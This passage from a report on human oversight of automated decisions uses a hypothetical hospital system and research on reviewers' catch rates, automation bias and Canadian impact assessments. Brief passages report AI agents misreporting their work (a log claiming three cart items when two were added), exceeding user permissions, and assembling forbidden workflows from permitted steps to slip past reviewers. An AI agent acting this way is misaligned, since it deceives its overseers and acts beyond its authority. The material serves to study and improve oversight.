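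People may still blame an overseer who could not have made a difference. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the human operator nearest to an automated system protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Management had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear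 Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

Certification can produce the same result. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. A software company could similarly argue that HEROS worked as specified because it displayed a range and gave the nurse an override button.

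Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that these accidents became public only after months of inquiries, whereas crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, as with the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. This is a good reason to record who controls what before an accident happens.

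*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent, including some that wrongly freeze customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each proposal. Her approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed, and the organisation remains accountable under the General Data Protection Regulation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns lawmakers against scapegoating people for failures outside their control.

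Restricting an overseer's options may also weaken her sense of responsibility. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

Assessments should still include names, since without them senior managers could avoid responsibility as easily as nurses. Next to each name, the hospital should record what that person can see and do, how much time she has, and who decided this. If the medical director approved one nurse for forty patients, the director's name belongs in the same entry. The overseer should also be able to add a dated objection that managers cannot delete.

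### Ben Green's critique

Fairer records do not make oversight work, and Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that it mostly doesn't. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world and sorted them by what they require:

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machines | 20 | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything |
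| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to override the wrong decisions |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual components either do not help or are very hard to achieve |

According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the functions that oversight policies assign to them. One of his reasons is theoretical. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

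Green's second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

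Green would assume that human oversight does not work until there is evidence that it does, and would make institutions justify it before they rely on it. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system could be used, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

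His critique is narrower than its title suggests, because he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. That describes the nurse who approves an allocation, but not the bed manager who looks for patterns every week or the committee that can reverse an extension.

### Designing and testing oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but think it is too early to dismiss oversight, because no one has yet defined what makes it effective. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes one of the successes, in which child-welfare call workers were more likely to override a risk score when the software had badly miscalculated it. Green cites this study too, but gives more weight to the evidence against oversight.

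If oversight sometimes works, its design should matter. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template for recording overseers' competence, authority, responsibilities and intentions. They recommend completing it separately for people who correct single outputs, people who watch the system's overall behaviour, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. They needed no experiment to find this weakness, which is easy to miss in a list of names.

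A completed template does not show that anyone catches errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of real overseers. A checklist is easy to complete, but an auditor can tick "has received adequate training" for someone who would miss every error. Tests provide better evidence, but they need expert staff, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. The obvious compromise is to start with a checklist and test whatever it leaves uncertain.

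Some duties are hard to test. An examiner would find it harder to plant an unfair length of stay in HEROS than a wrong one, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

Green and his critics both want evidence from real overseers, but they differ mainly on what to do before there is any. For a system that can send patients home too early, Green seems right to require that evidence first. Getting it need not be expensive, because the hospital can test its nurses on old cases before any patient depends on them.

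### The arithmetic of review

Such a test has to measure both how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct decisions she wrongly overturns. Suppose a hospital group makes 1,000 allocations a day with HEROS, and 40 of them (4%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 20. If she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 960 correct allocations, she adds about 29 new errors, and the group ends up with about 49 wrong allocations instead of 40.

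More generally, let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false-override rate. Then:

errors after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f]

Without review there are N × e errors. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

In the example, the left side is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0288, so the review does harm. The following variations change one number at a time.

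| Situation | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | 40 | 49 |
| She catches 75% of errors | 40 | 39 |
| She wrongly overturns only 1% | 40 | 30 |
| HEROS is wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 77 |
| HEROS is wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 35 |

The last two rows show that the same reviewer can help with a poor system and do harm with a good one. A software update that makes HEROS more accurate could therefore make a useful review harmful, even if nothing on the ward has changed. In a related result, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that a tendency to accept the AI's advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person.

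The reviewer might not need more skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs separately from how much evidence she wants before acting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for this ability, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0 − (−1.88) = 1.88.

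The best threshold depends on how rare errors are. If there are 24 correct allocations for every wrong one, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should override only when what she sees is at least 24 times as likely for a wrong allocation as for a correct one. She now overrides at about six times. If she waited for 24, the standard bell-curve model predicts that she would catch 23% of errors and overturn 0.4% of correct allocations. About 35 errors would remain, fewer than without her, but a manager who tracked only the catch rate would think she had become worse. Overall accuracy is not enough either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that it does not show where people set their thresholds. The assessment should therefore record both the share of errors she catches and the share of correct allocations she overturns.

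The calculation rests above all on the assumption that both kinds of error cost the same. If a missed error costs *M* and a false override costs *F*, review helps when

e × c × M > (1 − e) × f × F

In the original case, the review reduces harm if a missed error is more than 1.44 times as harmful as a false override. Sending a patient home too early may well be that much worse than keeping a bed for her too long, so the review could reduce harm even while it increases the number of errors. The hospital should record the ratio it assumes and who chose it.

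The formula also assumes that overriding a wrong prediction corrects it, but a nurse might change three days to four when the patient needs six. And it treats the catch rate as fixed, but in tests of face recognition systems, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that reviewers' detection rates fell by more than half at the strictest setting, where the software made fewer errors but the rest were harder to spot.

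The reviewer may also serve purposes other than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, urge regulators to choose among the many roles a person might play. A nurse who explains a discharge date to a worried patient, for example, does something useful that the formula leaves out.

### Whether the reviewers have enough time

A reviewer can catch errors only in cases she has time to read. The basic check is:

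cases × minutes per case ≤ reviewers × minutes each has for review

Reviewing 1,000 allocations a day at five minutes each takes 5,000 minutes. If each reviewer has six hours a day for this work, the hospital group needs 14 reviewers. With only three, it has 1,080 minutes, or about 65 seconds per allocation.

The group could have HEROS pass on only the uncertain cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that such an arrangement works only if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers can handle them; otherwise the queue keeps growing. If HEROS passes on 200 cases a day, reviewing them takes 1,000 of the three reviewers' 1,080 minutes. This works on an average day, but if one reviewer is ill, the other two have 720 minutes for the same work.

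A shortage of time also lowers the catch rate. In *Queue & AI*'s (2026) mathematical model, the best response to a growing queue is to let more of the AI's drafts through unchecked and spend less effort even on risky ones. A catch rate measured on a quiet afternoon therefore overstates what reviewers will catch on a full ward. Growth in the number of cases can also cancel out better accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. The hospital should repeat the staffing check before every scaling decision.

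Even with enough staff, checking everything may not be worthwhile. In the original case, reviewers spend 5,000 minutes to catch 20 errors, or 250 minutes per error. It is reasonable to spend four hours of nursing time preventing a dangerous discharge, but probably not correcting a shift schedule. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar comparison in an experiment with an AI reviewer. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 600, checking saves time only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

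AI agents take too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so adding staff would not solve the problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. A periodic summary would be too coarse to show whether the agent respected her commitments, so the paper proposes that she set rules, values and conditions in advance for when the agent should consult her, then inspect the logs afterwards and revise the rules.

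Writing an agent's rules in advance moves much of the overseer's work to a time when she can think. It also makes her answerable for the results even when she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. That seems fair only if she could also have refused to use the agent. Otherwise she becomes the new "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for failures she had little control over. The assessment should record who wrote the agent's rules, which version was in force, and who last compared them with the logs.

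### What a hospital still has to measure

An assessor can reject some arrangements without visiting the ward. An overseer who has no working way to intervene, or who has 65 seconds for a five-minute check, cannot make up for that by being diligent. The assessment therefore needs entries on her powers, information, workload and incentives, as well as the two rates and the assumed costs. But an assessor cannot establish by reasoning alone what the rates are for the nurses on a particular ward.

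The catch rate is easier to measure than the false-override rate. If nurses find 25 of 50 planted errors, their true rate probably lies between 36% and 64%, which is enough to show that they fall short of the 72% they would need in the original case. To distinguish a false-override rate of 3% from the break-even rate of 2.1%, the hospital needs about 1,300 correct predictions, or roughly five weeks of records from a wing with forty admissions a day. Someone also has to judge afterwards whether each prediction that a nurse overturned was correct.

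## Experiments on whether overseers catch and correct errors

In controlled experiments, researchers give people a machine's advice, some of it wrong or unfair, and count how often people correct it. A hospital that plants errors to test its nurses does the same on a small scale. The experimental results can't replace figures from the ward, but they give an assessor some idea of what to expect.

### Hiring and lending decisions in Italy and Germany

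*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

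Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending to them. About a third of the professionals got no AI recommendations, a third got the fair model's, and a third got the generic model's, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

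The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model. When they used the generic model, which favoured men, they discriminated against women despite the warning. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

But even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, calls this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

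People can therefore override a system often and still adopt its bias, so a high override rate does not prove that nurses correct unfair predictions. The hospital's periodic tests of overseers should include pairs of invented patient files that differ only in one detail, such as the patient's income, to check whether nurses treat both patients alike.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the hospital can respond to them with little effort in its training entry. It can specify when nurses should override HEROS, state that a patient's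 recovery comes before bed targets, and tell nurses each month how their overrides turned out.

The stakes in the experiment were small. The professionals earned about five euros each on average, and choosing someone to add up numbers has much smaller consequences than hiring them.

### Whether the person adds anything

A hospital also needs to know whether a nurse and HEROS together predict better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss.

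The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to gain. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, human-AI combinations were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI. Where the AI was better, giving people the final decision made the results worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, mentions the detection of fake reviews, in which AI alone was right 73% of the time and adding a person lowered the accuracy.

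Comparing the combination with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, is demanding, because the combination can beat unaided people and still do worse than the AI. But it is the right comparison for deciding whether approval adds accuracy. The hospital should therefore record three error rates from the same set of past patients: nurses alone, HEROS alone, and nurses who can see HEROS's predictions. With only the third rate, the hospital can't tell whether the nurses are making the predictions more or less accurate.

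These experiments predate today's models, but better AI does not automatically improve how well people and AI perform together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so those who had access made little use of its capabilities.

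The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a more encouraging result. It analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases and found that groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two made different errors, which cancelled out.

That benefit depends on nurses and HEROS continuing to make different errors. If a nurse sees "three days" before she has thought about the patient, her estimate may shift towards three, and then she and HEROS will be wrong about the same patients. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

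The assessment should therefore have an entry for independent judgement, which records whether the nurse enters her own estimate first and whether the software hides the prediction until she does. If each estimate takes one minute, a wing with forty admissions a day would need forty minutes a day. A hospital that can't spare the time could ask for estimates only for emergency patients, for whom HEROS is least reliable. Comparing nurses' estimates before and after they see the prediction would also show how often they change their minds, and whether they were right to.

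### Experience and effort

Hospitals often assume that senior staff will notice bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

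| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also reports, from a smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents, that those with more training were much less prone to the bias.

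Both experiments compared people who already differed in experience, so they provide little evidence about the effect of half a day's training. "Twenty years on the ward" is a good sign in the training entry, but it doesn't replace a test that includes wrong predictions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The workload entry should therefore include the time an override takes as well as the time for reading the file.

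According to the report, automation bias also seems to vary with how accountable people are. A hospital can't determine from this general finding whether a signature, a monthly review or a conversation with the medical director would reduce the bias most, so the hospital should not count a signature as a remedy until its own tests show an effect.

### Explanations and clearer screens

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its output. The earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can make people rely on AI even more, and that they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If HEROS explained a three-day prediction by "good general health", a nurse could only choose whether to believe it. If it displayed "no previous heart disease" with a link to the patient's history, she could see in seconds that the software had missed something.

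Explanations may do more for fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a November 2026 experiment on parole decisions, found the improvement described in its title. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which also counts the times they were right to agree. A hospital that used this measure would penalise nurses for accepting good predictions.

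Helping people find errors in the work of an AI that is usually right has proved difficult. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on two studies with human judges, reached this conclusion. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe similar difficulty with an agent that looks things up on the web. In their first study, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

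They then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a technology company checked answers with the old screen and the new one. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the old screen and 77% with the new, which was no meaningful improvement. With the new screen, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

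Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The rise in false confidence is a reason to test a new HEROS screen by how many errors nurses catch with it, since they might well prefer a screen that makes them miss more errors.

Giving reviewers more information had a clearer effect in an experiment on requests that look harmless in isolation (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). In one case, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse, because the recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary.

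Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
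| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The benefit of the last arrangement over the plain log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more.

Fuller screens take longer to read, so reading time belongs in the workload entry. For the agent version of HEROS, 480 approvals a day would take about two hours at 16 seconds each and almost four and a half hours at 33 seconds. The fuller screens also made reviewers refuse more safe requests. By the break-even condition for review, all four screens would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if at least about 15% of requests were unsafe, assuming that refusing a safe request is as bad as approving an unsafe one.

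Hossain and colleagues also tested software that traced where each file came from and blocked forbidden actions itself. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. The two tests used different cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest putting a rule into the agent's permissions wherever software can check it, so the nurse can focus on the rest.

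### Warnings, feedback and practice

Alerts can show overseers when to look more closely. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with agents that attackers had turned against them, and concluded that effective warnings interrupt the work and are quick to verify. Quick verification matters on a ward where most alerts are false, because a nurse has to spend time ruling out a problem after each one.

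The effect of a warning may also wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed, in two the checks failed visibly, and in two the code was correct.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Even so, the result gives hospitals little reason to expect that an incident last month will keep nurses alert.

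In 79% of the cases where participants missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. Time was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of that time without typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged oversight by clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

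Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, while self-rated beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For HEROS, this suggests choosing overseers who know how patients recover from surgery over those who only know the software.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how well their first solutions had worked. There was no comparison group without this feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. Regular tests with planted errors would give nurses both practice and feedback. However, researchers in these experiments planted errors to measure people's performance, and did not test whether doing so on a working ward keeps nurses alert.

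### Rules that people set for an agent in advance

Since nobody can approve every step an agent takes, Baum and colleagues proposed that overseers write rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried a simple version of this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

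Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who set their own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 40%, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group with the AI filter. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they said yes 67% of the time. Their rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. Participants in all three groups felt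 they had a high degree of control.

The second group's result is just as relevant to a hospital. The filter referred every excessive action to a person, and people still approved 46% of them. Almost half of the problems can therefore remain even when an alert catches them all. The assessment needs to record both how often the alert is right and what overseers do after it.

The exact figures warrant some caution. One action counted as "excessive" was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved and many users would probably welcome. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with its own rules, so the assignment was not entirely random. Even so, a hospital that relies on standing rules for an agent should record how many of them settle a decision. If most of them are "ask the nurse", the hospital should include them in the workload entry too.

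### Endoscopists without their AI

The fallback for HEROS is a manual bed list, which works only if nurses can still estimate a patient's stay without HEROS. There is evidence from four Polish endoscopy centres that such skills may fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied the centres after they introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. The software was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

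Before the centres had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This study was observational, so it does not prove that the AI caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways, and notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

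The doctors may also have been busier after the software was introduced, since the study includes 795 examinations from before then and 1,382 from after, counting those with AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so not every measure got worse.

The possibility is serious enough to justify a simple precaution. The hospital could hide HEROS's predictions for one day a month, have nurses estimate each stay themselves, and compare their accuracy with the figure from before it adopted HEROS. The periodic-test entry would then cover whether nurses can take over from the system as well as correct it. If their accuracy had fallen, the hospital would need to give them more practice before it could call the manual list a safe fallback.

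### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments were short. Participants took about 11 minutes in Yan's experiment and about 20 in Hossain and colleagues', while a nurse might work with HEROS for years. Nobody's health or job depended on the answers. People may be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had little reason to care about it. The bias was much weaker, or absent, where experts did something close to their normal work. This gives some reason for optimism about nurses, though the mammogram results show that experts can still err badly on a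 familiar task.

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be on a ward. Three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. People who see an error once a week may look less carefully than people who see one every few minutes, so a hospital should expect its staff to catch a smaller share of errors than participants did, other things being equal.

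These experiments also relied on older AI systems. The Joint Research Centre used a simple statistical model, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

For an impact assessment, the largest gap in these experiments is that none tested the decision to halt a system. In the experiments on hiring, mammograms and agents, people accepted, refused or corrected one item at a time. They never had to decide whether to stop a system that a whole hospital was using, with incomplete evidence and colleagues who wanted it to keep running. Catch rates for single predictions are therefore weak evidence of whether the night site manager would halt HEROS in time. The hospital could learn more from an unannounced drill in which a test copy starts to produce short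 predictions at two in the morning and she has to decide what to do.

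## What published assessments, registers and interviews show about practice

In a small sample of published Canadian assessments, departments recorded whether a safeguard existed or was planned, but gave little evidence that anyone had tried it. An unannounced night drill, for example, would show whether human oversight works when it is needed.

Canadian practice is easy to examine because federal departments publish their completed questionnaires. The four discussed here concern unemployment benefits, staff pay, visitor visas and work permits. They illustrate the kinds of answers departments give, but can't show how common each kind is because they are not a random sample.

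### Four Canadian assessments

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for Employment Insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can close the cases with no predicted change and leave the rest to its officers.

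The department answered "yes" when asked whether people can override the system, whether it logs overrides and whether it has assigned accountability for the system. But the model is meant to spare officers from working through the closed cases. An officer looks at one only if it comes up in a random spot check or the claimant inquires, and a claimant who doesn't know that a recalculation was due has little reason to inquire. The assessment does not specify how many cases officers check, or who would stop the closures if the checks revealed problems.

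Employment and Social Development Canada also puts the model's accuracy at 90% for claims whose benefits do not change. This could mean that nine in ten closed cases needed no change, so closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some too high and some too low. It could instead mean that the model finds nine in ten of the cases that need no change, which would not show how many closures are wrong. A spot check of 1,000 closed cases would show roughly what share were wrongly closed, but it would correct only the errors among those 1,000.

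According to other answers, the department has no process for granting, monitoring and revoking access to the system, or for collecting feedback from its users. An officer who noticed a pattern of wrong closures would have no set way to report it. The only person named in the document is the senior economic analyst who completed it.

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which runs the pay system for federal employees, assessed an AI assistant meant to help its compensation agents work through a backlog of pay cases. The Open Government Portal lists the release date of PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* as April 2024. The department was designing the assistant and testing it on synthetic data. The assistant looks up information and recommends steps, and the agents decide each case.

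| Safeguard | Employment Insurance model | Pay assistant (mostly planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned accountability for the system | Yes | Yes |
| Human override | Yes | Yes |
| Log of overrides | Yes | Yes |
| Audit trail shows the authorised decision-maker | No | Yes |
| Process for granting, monitoring and revoking access | No | Yes |
| Way for users to give feedback | No | Yes |
| Way for affected people to challenge a decision | Yes | No |

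The first three rows are identical, although an agent decides every pay case and the Employment Insurance program can close a case that no officer has reviewed. The yes-or-no questions on overrides do not capture this difference, so a reader has to find it in the project descriptions. Each "yes" also earns the department points towards its mitigation score, two for an override and one for logging overrides, whether or not anyone has tested them.

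Most of the pay assistant's safeguards were still promises, because the questions for a system in design are about what it will do. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments must review, approve and update their published assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Checking whether PSPC kept its promises requires a later version.

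PSPC reports one result from its trials, that agents spent on average 22% less time handling a case. The agents had told the department that looking up information by hand was a main cause of delay, so the saving may well come from less manual searching. But it could also come from agents checking less carefully, and the average alone can't show which.

### Officers who do not see the sorting rules

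Systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) account for nearly half of Canada's published assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of an IRCC system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer still screens each applicant for admissibility and makes the final decision.

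This makes responsibility for individual decisions fairly clear. IRCC's briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* likewise states that the department's AI tools can neither make nor recommend refusals. But the assessment also states that officers will not know the rules for sorting applications or receive the system's analysis.

Officers who never see a prediction can't defer to it, which is a good reason to keep it from them. Similarly, a nurse who estimates a patient's stay before seeing the HEROS figure forms her own opinion first. But officers who don't see the predictions can't easily tell when the sorting has gone wrong. If a bad rule sent too many applicants from one country to a slower queue, each officer would see ordinary files and nobody would see the pattern. Someone else has to monitor the sorting, and the assessment should identify that person as well as the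 officers.

Having an officer make the final decision also does not prevent the harm caused by waiting. Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from online immigration forums. In the posts, one applicant wanted her parents with her before she gave birth, and another had a job offer that would expire. IRCC had rated the system's impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

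The posts are weak evidence about the system itself. Only roughly 160 of them, about 5%, belonged to the topics specific to visitor visas, and people with problems are more likely to post. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants often have no way of knowing whether the sorting affected their case, so they can't tell whether it caused their delay. But a department that recorded waiting times for each queue could find out whether the sorting delayed some groups more than others.

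The assessment has little space for such details, since only nine of its 65 questions about risk call for a long written answer. The National Research Council's peer review provides some of them. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which people can follow step by step, and supports retraining it every three months. The reviewers suggested experimenting with more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This record is useful because the choice affects oversight and does not appear in the questionnaire.

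IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for work permits lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A". Having several contributors probably helps, since people involved in the Canadian process told the World Privacy Forum that assessments improve when legal and subject specialists work on them with IT staff. But a reader with a question still needs one person to contact, and a department could easily list that person alongside the contributors.

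### Public registers

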